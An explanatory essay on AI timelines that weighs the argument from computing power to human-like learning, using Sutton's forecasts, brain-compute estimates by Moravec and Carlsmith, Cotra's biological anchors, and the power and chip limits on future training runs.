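# Will growth in computing power produce AI that learns as flexibly as humans, and by when?

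## What is the argument from computing power to human-like learning?

The argument from computing power is a way of forecasting when machines will match human intelligence. Computers have grown faster and cheaper for decades, and a brain does only a finite amount of calculation. A machine with the computing power of a brain should therefore eventually become affordable, and proponents expect the software to follow soon after. The statistician I. J. Good used a version of the argument in 1970. About a dozen of the 21 forecasts in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* rely on hardware trends.

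Forecasters have applied the argument to "human-level AI", "strong AI" and artificial general intelligence (AGI), often without saying exactly what the machine must be able to do. A more precise target is a human-like learner, which is a system that learns as flexibly as a person does, from few examples, in unfamiliar tasks, and without losing what it already knew.

### Compute, weights and architecture

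Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip with a speed of 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results and passes a total to the next layer. A new network has random weights, so its output is meaningless. During training, the computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. Over enough examples, the weights come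 to store the patterns in the examples. Each use of a weight requires at least one multiplication and one addition, so the amount of computation needed rises with the size of the network and the number of examples.

The architecture is the system's design, meaning its structure and the rule by which it changes with experience, but not what it then learns. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, made the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student. Asked whether one mind would someday do everything, he answered that there would be one design and many minds, and Javed added that each would learn different things from its own experience. People have to invent the design, but the contents of each mind come from running that design on data, and more computing power directly allows more of that.

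### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The compute available for AI will keep growing.
2. A human-like learner needs a finite amount of compute.
3. Once that amount is available, people can write an architecture that learns like a human.
4. So such systems will arrive near a date that one can estimate.

Premises 1 and 2 are about hardware, and premise 3 is about ideas. The conclusion needs all of them, but the arithmetic behind most published dates covers only the hardware. Suppose that a fixed budget buys C₀ of compute today, that this amount doubles every *d* years, and that a human-like learner needs C*. The hardware then becomes affordable after

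*d* × log₂(C*/C₀) years.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold shortfall takes about 15 years to close. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten makes the predicted date only about five years too early. This is why people with a very rough idea of how much the brain computes have still felt able to predict the decade.

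But the formula estimates only when enough compute will be affordable. A human-like learner also requires an architecture that can use that compute, and nobody has a doubling time for predicting when someone will find one.

The premises are also less independent than they appear in the list. C* depends on the design, because a less efficient architecture needs more compute. The human brain is good evidence that some finite amount of compute is enough, but it is weaker evidence that the first working design will be as efficient as the brain. How much compute the brain uses is also uncertain. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, took the existence of people as proof that machines can learn this way. He also allowed that neurons may do more computing than researchers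 think, which would make the task harder.

One argument that the necessary ideas will arrive on time appeals to incentives. In notes updated in 2016, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than particular technical solutions, because the economic pressure is to achieve the capability. A forecaster can then expect somebody to find a working architecture without knowing which one. But incentives are much better evidence that the ideas will come eventually than that they will come soon after the hardware. Some of the analyses that AI Impacts lists make this complaint. The philosopher David Chalmers doubted hardware extrapolation because the algorithms looked hard to develop, and Luke Muehlhauser objected that hardware trends alone settle little, because AI also needs software, which may advance in jumps.

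People who accept the argument have disagreed about how far software will lag behind hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made his 1978 forecast conditional on software keeping pace. In 1988, David Waltz allowed perhaps another twenty years after the hardware arrived. In 2012, Marcus Hutter expected software not to lag far behind. None of them based their estimates on a measured rate of progress in ideas.

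### Sutton's 2015 forecast

Sutton's 2015 talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, is a short example from someone who has worked on the ideas behind AI himself. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the talk, he described the goal as understanding the principles of intelligence well enough to create beings as intelligent as ourselves. He thought this was very probable in the long run, given the economic pressure towards it and the difficulty of stopping everyone from trying. He put the chance at 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and about 90% eventually.

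Right after giving these odds, Sutton showed a 1998 chart by Moravec in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computation in 2030 as in 2015, and about a hundred thousand times as much in 2040. But the slides don't connect the curve to the percentages. Sutton did not say how much computing power human-level AI needs or why 2030 should be the first milestone.

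In Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton* (2017), Sutton said that people had long expected enough computing power for strong AI by 2030, but that cheap hardware would not be sufficient and even the smartest researchers might need ten more years to develop the algorithms. He expected the hardware to come first because available hardware pushes people to work on the software, and clever people achieve less with small computers. AI Impacts similarly reads the talk as giving an even chance that the software will follow within a decade of sufficient hardware.

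The forecast is therefore an expert's judgement about premise 3, with a hardware trend to anchor it in time. The judgement is also more cautious than "even chance within a decade" suggests. The probability of success is 25% before 2030 and another 25% between 2030 and 2040. If 2030 arrived without success or other news, someone who held these odds would put the chance of success in the following decade at 25 out of the remaining 75, or one in three.

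Sutton has stood by his estimates. In *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), an article from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), he again put the chance by 2030 at about one in four, rising steeply afterwards as computing gets cheaper. He repeated one in four by 2030 and 50/50 by 2040 in a 2025 interview, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, where he also doubted that language models lead to full intelligence. A 25% chance by 2030 was a bolder claim in 2025 than in 2015 because less time remained. Spread evenly, it means nearly 6% a year over five years, compared with about 2% a year over fifteen.

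In the talk, Sutton contrasted two approaches to building such a system. The first is design, in which engineers build machines to match their intuitions about how their own minds work. The second is meta-design, in which they write only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. He judged that AI researchers had usually found design more appealing in the short run but meta-design more successful in the long run, a view he later expanded in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

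If he is right about that, premise 3 is easier to satisfy than it seems. Programmers need to write only a general learning procedure, perhaps a fairly short one, which can use growing computing power to learn what an intelligent being knows about chairs, sentences or other people. This is the best reason the talk offers for expecting hardware and software to arrive close together.

Growth in computing power does not remove the need for ideas, and Sutton did not claim that it did. His plan depended on solving "a key technical problem", which he specified as efficient, online, off-policy learning. Off-policy learning means learning about courses of action that one does not carry through. A person who sees a bottle of water on a table may never pick it up, he told Synced, but can still learn something about what would happen if they did. In 2017 he still called this the big technical challenge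 of his field. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed described the obstacle to continual learning in deep networks as entirely a gap in algorithms. By the account of two people who very much want the argument to succeed, the general principles were still incomplete eleven years after the talk.

In the slides, Sutton also extended the steady improvement of Go programs and projected a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, nine years ahead of that projection. Sutton credited its success largely to combining an existing search method with deep reinforcement learning. Optimists can take encouragement from how early this new combination of ideas succeeded, but the example gives little reason to think that anyone can predict when new ideas will arrive.

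### What learning like a human involves

Someone's first months at a new job are a clear example of flexible learning. On her first day, a colleague shows her once how to file an expense claim, and she files the next one herself. In the third week, a client asks for something no manual covers, and she works out how to do it. After six months, she knows which requests are urgent and what her manager dislikes in a report, and she still has the skills she arrived with. Researchers can test these abilities separately.

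People can learn some skills from few examples. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed the example of a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice. The teenager already has many years of experience with seeing and moving, however, and evolution may have supplied much of the ability to do both. Sutskever replies that people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutton told Synced that learning depends on earlier experience, and that one learns slowly so that one can learn fast. A fair test should therefore measure both how many new examples a system needs and how much related experience it had beforehand.

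Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Most adults can do this even though they do not know where the cups are and may not recognise the coffee maker. A test of the ability to master unfamiliar tasks has to use tasks whose solutions the system cannot have seen in training, because otherwise recall would be mistaken for learning.

**Continuing to learn without forgetting.** An accountant who learns new software can still draw up an invoice, but a neural network may lose old skills when it learns something new. Adjusting the whole network to fit a single new example can damage what earlier training stored in the same weights, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A test of this ability therefore has to check both whether the system improves with practice and whether it keeps its old skills.

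A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported that a language model's suggestions for an essay were poor until he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. Its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model had picked up something of his taste from very little material, but by the end of the session it had lost all of that understanding. By contrast, a spam filter that its makers retrain every night on millions of messages stays up to date, but it needs a vast supply of examples to do so.

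### Why expert skill is a different target

Language models now do a good deal of expert work, but a high score on a task doesn't show how a model acquired the skill or how quickly it would learn another. In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever illustrates this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Their contest results may be similar, but most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because their developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

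Patel argues from an employer's perspective that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks but does not improve with practice as his human editors have. He compares instructing it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of written notes. In December, Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were training models in advance to browse the web or build Excel spreadsheets. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if a "human-like learner" were close. This is only suggestive, because a company might teach a common skill once, centrally, if that costs less than having every copy learn it on the job.

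*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by the same distinction, whether a system must be able to learn tasks or already be able to do them. OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about doing tasks, while François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Some definitions, such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), combine the two. That paper sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0% to 100%, with the ability to keep learning new information as one item among several. A full score would require that ability, but a system could score well on mathematics and speed without it.

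Sutskever separates the targets by saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning continually. He imagines a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but is eager to start, and who could be sent to become a programmer or a doctor. That mind would be a human-like learner, but it would fail any test that asks it to do most jobs today. A system trained in every common occupation might pass such a test and still be unable to learn an occupation that did not exist when it was trained.

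Definitions based on learning also have problems. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that "learning" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether merely adapting to instructions in a prompt counts. A model trained on a broad enough range of tasks could also seem to be learning when it is mostly relying on what its training already covered. Evaluators can partly address these problems by testing each ability separately on new material and counting the examples the model is given.

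Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They note that Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess only by human standards, and that ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in principle, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The argument from computing power doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only a machine that learns as flexibly as people do, whatever their limits. Because that target is bounded, it is easier to believe that a finite amount of computing power would be enough to reach it.

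How to read a forecast depends heavily on its target. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates current trends to a "digital worker" that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. That date also applies to human-like learning only if a worker can't hold most jobs for long without learning on the job. Patel believes such learning is necessary. He expected that if progress stopped with the models of mid-2025, they would displace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because they could not build up context as an employee does.

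## How much computation would a human-like learner need?

Estimates of the computation a human-like learner would need range from about 10²² to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Uncertainty about the brain's speed explains only about four of those nineteen orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether to count only the computation a brain does while a person grows up, or also the computation evolution took to produce that brain.

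The brain's speed, in FLOP per second, indicates how powerful a computer would have to be to keep up with a person. The total to compare with an AI model's training is the amount of computation, in FLOP, needed to turn an untrained system into a capable one. Most estimates of this total start from an estimate of the brain's speed.

### The speed of a brain

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand fairly well what the retina does, and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so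 matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ instructions per second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. Neither method establishes whether the tissue that plans a holiday takes as little computation to imitate as the tissue that detects edges. His figure also works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that very efficient programs would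 instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

A more common method counts the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, a pulse travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the pulse raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the connection's strength. A computer can represent this change as a single addition. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives a rough estimate of the brain's speed in additions per second.

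Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed this method and several others in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He assumed that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 pulses per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Many earlier estimates had assumed far higher rates, often around 100 pulses per second, which Carlsmith thought too high, mainly because firing uses energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 pulses per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

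But one addition per pulse may be too simple. The effect of a pulse rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one researcher budgeted 40 FLOP for that alone. A model must also compute when each neuron fires and how its synapses change as the brain learns. Allowing for these complications, Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. The range covers learning as well as moment-to-moment signalling, which matters if the aim is a machine that keeps learning.

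Overall, he judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Physics provides some support for a ceiling in that region. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to erase at most about 10²² bits per second.

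Nobody knows how much biological detail a working model would need. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a simple network model to 10⁴³ for a simulation of individual molecules. He also discusses the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists had mapped its wiring by 1986, but in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. At about one FLOP per second for each connection, simulating the worm's nervous system would take around 10⁴ FLOP per second, which computers could supply decades ago. Either estimates like this leave out much of what neurons do, or computers are fast enough and researchers don't yet know how to build the simulation.

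Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, by whatever method. Some people object to comparing brains with computers at all, because a brain is a noisy and partly chemical organ that does not multiply decimal numbers. Carlsmith replies that it makes little sense to ask how many bricks a steel bridge "is", but you can still work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic.

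I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, 

but it covers only arithmetic. A computer must also store the strengths of all those synapses and fetch them quickly enough to use them. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose creator lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory to hold them, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and too little memory would spend most of its time idle.

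### The computation in a lifetime

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. A single chip of that speed would also take thirty years, but ten thousand of them running at full speed would take a little over a day.

Developers had passed this total by 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM by that year. Its estimates for later models are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which are 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure.

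At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP per second and a lifetime takes 10²² FLOP. GPT-4's training used 2,000 times as much. At the high end, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times what GPT-4's training used and a fifth of what Grok 4's used. The total would be out of reach only if the brain were much faster. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's training.

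If a lifetime of brain activity is the right measure, sufficient hardware has existed since 2022 or earlier on the central estimate, and since Grok 4 at the latest on the high estimate. Developers would then lack only the architecture (premise 3) to build a human-like learner.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did the same calculation for Open Philanthropy but doubted that the result was the right measure. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She thought a single model with that impact would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, so her target is close to a human-like learner. She called her estimates biological anchors because each starts from a biological quantity and adjusts it for the state of AI methods in 2020.

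Cotra raised the lifetime figure from 10²⁴ to about 10²⁷ FLOP to allow for designs and learning methods less efficient than the brain's. Epoch AI explains in its summary of her work that engineers' products are often less efficient than nature's. She then gave less weight to low totals, which raised the median again, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. She did this partly because the unadjusted figure was only about ten times the compute that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and AlphaStar had not had a transformative effect.

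Grok 4's training used half of 10²⁷ FLOP and a twentieth of 10²⁸, so on the adjusted figures the hardware is close but not quite sufficient. But the extra factor of 10,000 is a judgement about how far human designs fall short of the brain, which makes it an estimate of premise 3 expressed in FLOP. A better architecture would shrink the factor, and neuroscience could not establish its size.

### What a newborn already has

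A more fundamental objection to the lifetime figure is that it counts only the years after birth and leaves out evolution. Cotra thinks that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection likely shaped the brain's structure, its systems of motivation and attention, and the ways its synapses change.

The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much of what an adult knows. It contains about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. That is at most one bit per 16,000 synapses, so the genome cannot specify each synapse's strength. Moravec contrasted people with insects, whose genomes are large enough to specify the connections of each of their hundred thousand or so neurons. He thought the human brain begins as largely regular structures that experience then shapes.

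On this argument, evolution supplied mainly an architecture, along with whatever inborn knowledge a compact description can produce, and experience supplied most of the weights. An engineer who already had the architecture would not need to repeat evolution's work, so the lifetime figure would be a reasonable estimate of the computation needed to train one such system.

But the engineer does not have that description, and even a short one can be very hard to find, just as a twelve-character password may take longer to guess than anyone can wait. The reply therefore supports the lifetime figure only as an estimate of what a human-like learner needs once someone has designed it. Finding the design is a separate requirement, which could take anything from the work of a few researchers to a search on the scale of evolution.

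Cotra's evolution anchor, a high-end estimate, counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors, and of the other animals in their populations, since neurons first appeared. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10²¹ of these creatures were alive at any time, each with on average the computing power of a nematode, roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over some 10¹⁶ seconds (hundreds of millions of years), the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is also her median. That is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

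Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considers this figure very conservative. He argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error, because training corrects the weights at every step, whereas evolution depends on some random variants leaving more offspring than others. But the figure could also be too low, because it covers only nervous systems. These evolved in an environment with weather, food and predators, and a programmer repeating the process would have to simulate some of that too. Whether the search would then succeed is a separate question about premise 3.

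Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and a critic of such estimates, placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, according to a summary in *Bio Anchors*. He expected new methods to move AI from the wasteful evolutionary end towards the childhood end. That seems sensible, but the two ends differ by seventeen powers of ten. Even though the formula for dates uses the logarithm of computation, a gap that wide corresponds to about 85 years at one doubling every 18 months.

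### Training a network with present methods

Cotra gave the most weight to a different approach, which avoids both childhood and evolution. Suppose that developers build a neural network of the usual kind, make it about as large as a brain, and train it until it can do what is required. The compute they need is

*F* × *H* × *N*.

Here *F* is the computation the network does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. *H* is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, so *F* × *H* is the compute per example. *N* is the number of examples. Larger networks need more examples, so Cotra set *N* = *K* × *P*^α, where *P* is the number of weights and *K* and α come from evidence about how existing systems learn. With α at 0.8, a value she uses in one calculation, doubling the number of weights raises the number of examples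 by about 74%.

She applied the formula to a modest version of human-like learning, a network that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed three billion weights, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second (somewhat less than a mouse brain) and hour-long examples, since people take hours to learn a game well. The result was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for about 60 billion examples, at a cost of $200 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about the same amount of compute, but largely to predict text, so GPT-4 did not test her calculation.

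Cotra set *F* for a transformative model at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human-made designs may be less efficient than the brain. She inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, from the usual ratio of computation to weights in existing networks. She called the remaining quantity, *H*, her biggest source of uncertainty.

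*H* is how much experience the trainer needs before it can tell whether a small change made the network better or worse, which is not simply how long a task takes. The result is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but may take years when a model runs a company. The estimate multiplies *H* by the other factors, so making *H* a thousand times as long means training needs a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered three ranges for *H*: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to 32 years).

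Cotra's genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer weights. It assumes one weight for each of the 750 million bytes in the genome and examples lasting between one and 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that each grow into a large brain, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical because such a network would do millions of operations per weight at each step, compared with between one and a hundred in current designs, and nobody knew how to build one. If it were easy, she reasoned, a system that learned new video games like a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train, and somebody would probably have made one by 2020.

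The table compares her medians with Grok 4's estimated training compute. It also shows the weight she gave each anchor, according to Epoch AI. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of the anchors are too low.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, raw | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | – |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 20 | 5% |
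| Neural network, short examples | 10³¹ | 20,000 | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million | 10% |
| Neural network, medium examples | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million | 30% |
| Neural network, long examples | 10³⁸ | 200 billion | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 10% |

All of these medians assume the methods of 2020, and better methods would lower them. Cotra combined the medians with forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms to reach a median date of about 2050. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but defends it as a way to set limits on timelines. That use is easier to justify because the estimates in the middle of the table depend heavily on one unmeasured quantity.

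### How long must each example last?

Cotra argues from evolution that training a network to learn as efficiently as a person might require examples that last months or years. If natural selection favoured animals that learned well, each comparison of how well two similar animals learned took roughly a generation. She did not expect researchers to write by hand a learning rule as efficient as a person's, since the standard training method had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient.

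There are several ways around this. A trainer can reward behaviour that usually pays off later, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before she could notice the benefit. Long tasks may also break into short ones. Karnofsky suggests that a model that has practised writing a good next sentence a million times may be able to write a whole essay without ever training on complete ones. And excellent short-term tactics can sometimes make up for mediocre long-term strategy. This is how OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

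It is very hard to guess how much such shortcuts reduce the average. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. A share of 80% gives an effective length of 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much computation for training. No experiment had measured the share. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found the treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought the important tasks lay nearer the end of the range that requires the least computation.

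The answer probably depends on the kind of AI. Cotra expected networks trained on short examples to do much valuable work, such as answering customer service calls, which mostly requires learning to produce a sensible next sentence. This resembles the expert skill that current models already have. It is less clear how short examples alone would teach a system to do what the new employee did in her first six months, because a change that helps it today might make it forget something it needs months later. If developers can find signals that quickly show whether a change improves long-term learning, the requirement could be near 10³¹ FLOP or lower, even with 2020 methods. If they have to wait months to see whether each change helped, it could be closer to 10³⁸ FLOP.

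## How long can computing power for AI keep growing?

Computing power for AI will probably keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2028, because developers have already raised much of the money and begun work on the data center sites. Growth after that depends on power stations and chip factories, which take longer to build, and on AI earning enough to pay for them. Most of the growth so far has come from larger budgets, and budgets will reach a limit before computing stops getting cheaper.

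### Three trends that people call "Moore's law"

The original Moore's law concerns transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. For decades, the number per chip doubled about every two years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes the law as an expectation that the chip industry organised its investment around, not a theorem. Lu adds that better transistors alone no longer deliver enough improvement, so engineers also look for gains in less precise arithmetic, memory design and software.

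Forecasts of human-level AI have usually relied on a different trend, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.6 years. At that rate, it would grow only about fiftyfold over the fifteen years to 2030, compared with a thousandfold on the chart Sutton showed in 2015.

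The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. No chip improved that quickly, so developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer.

### What makes a training run larger

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

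cost of the hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × running time × share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves.

Pilz and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year, because developers used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. The cost of the hardware doubled each year. Epoch AI found in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that training runs also became about 20% longer each year.

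| What grows | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | 1.2× | 3.8 years |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | 2.6 years |
| Hardware cost of the leading supercomputer | 2× | 1 year |
| Speed of the leading supercomputer | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5 months |

If spending doubles each year, each dollar buys 30% more computing power and training runs last 20% longer, the computing power used in a run grows about 3.1 times a year. The remaining factor of 1.6 has to come from other changes, such as using a larger share of the available chips for one run or getting closer to their rated speed. Neither can continue for long, because a run cannot use more chips than are available or exceed their rated speed. Run length also has a practical limit. Epoch AI doubted that developers would train one model for more than a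 year, because better methods would appear in the meantime.

80,000 Hours divides the growth differently, into a factor of 2.5 from spending more on each run, 1.3 from faster chips and another 1.3 from adapting chips to AI. Spending on a run already reflects its length, because longer runs cost more. On either breakdown, higher spending accounts for around three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, the original argument assumed that budgets would stay fixed and that computing power would grow as prices fell.

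No public estimate of training compute has appeared for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI had limited data on such models after early 2025, and Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026. The hardware's capacity is easier to estimate. Epoch AI measures a site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a million running at 40% of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, seven times Grok 4's total. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis to reach slightly more than a million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

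### Electric power

The speed of a data center is its power supply multiplied by the number of operations its chips perform per joule. Operations per joule rose by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training compute would grow about threefold a year if power doubled and training runs got 20% longer each year. Without the extra power, it would grow only about 50% a year.

Power at the largest sites has grown at this pace or faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the leading system used 13 MW in January 2019 and 280 MW in 2025, a doubling every 13 months. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW for its computing equipment in September 2026, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average. By November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037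 MW.

If the record doubles every year from 946 MW, the largest site would need 1.9 GW in September 2027, 3.8 GW in 2028, 7.6 GW in 2029, 15 GW in 2030 and 30 GW in 2031. Cooling and other overheads would add perhaps a fifth, bringing the 2031 total to about 36 GW. Epoch AI puts peak demand at 19 GW in the Netherlands and about 31 GW in New York State, so this one site would need more power than either. If the record doubled every ten months instead, the site would need 60 GW in 2031, before overheads.

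Known plans fall short of yearly doubling, which requires 3.8 GW by September 2028. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) would have 2.263 GW that year. A company could still catch up, because builders have taken some sites to gigawatt scale in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025). However, the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build.

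Developers have several ways around a shortage of grid power. xAI used mobile generators at its first Colossus data center because the local grid could not supply enough. For the largest campuses proposed in Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which would need several gigawatts, developers would build and run their own off-grid power supply. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so 80,000 Hours thinks developers could afford two or three times the current price.

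Developers can also split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single developer could gather 2 to 45 GW this way by 2030, and thought the data links between sites would be easier to secure than the power. A single 30 GW site is therefore unlikely ever to exist, but that alone would not stop training compute from growing. A limit on the national electricity supply would be harder to avoid. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at current levels. Ten times as many chips would need 40%.

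### Chips and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently, its most advanced factories mostly made chips for phones, so TSMC could increase AI chip production much faster than it built factories, by using capacity that had gone to phone chips. AI chips now use about half of these factories' capacity, so after one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories.

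Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours says that from 2029, ASML working at full capacity might support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about eleven years, compared with a little over three if computing power quadrupled every year.

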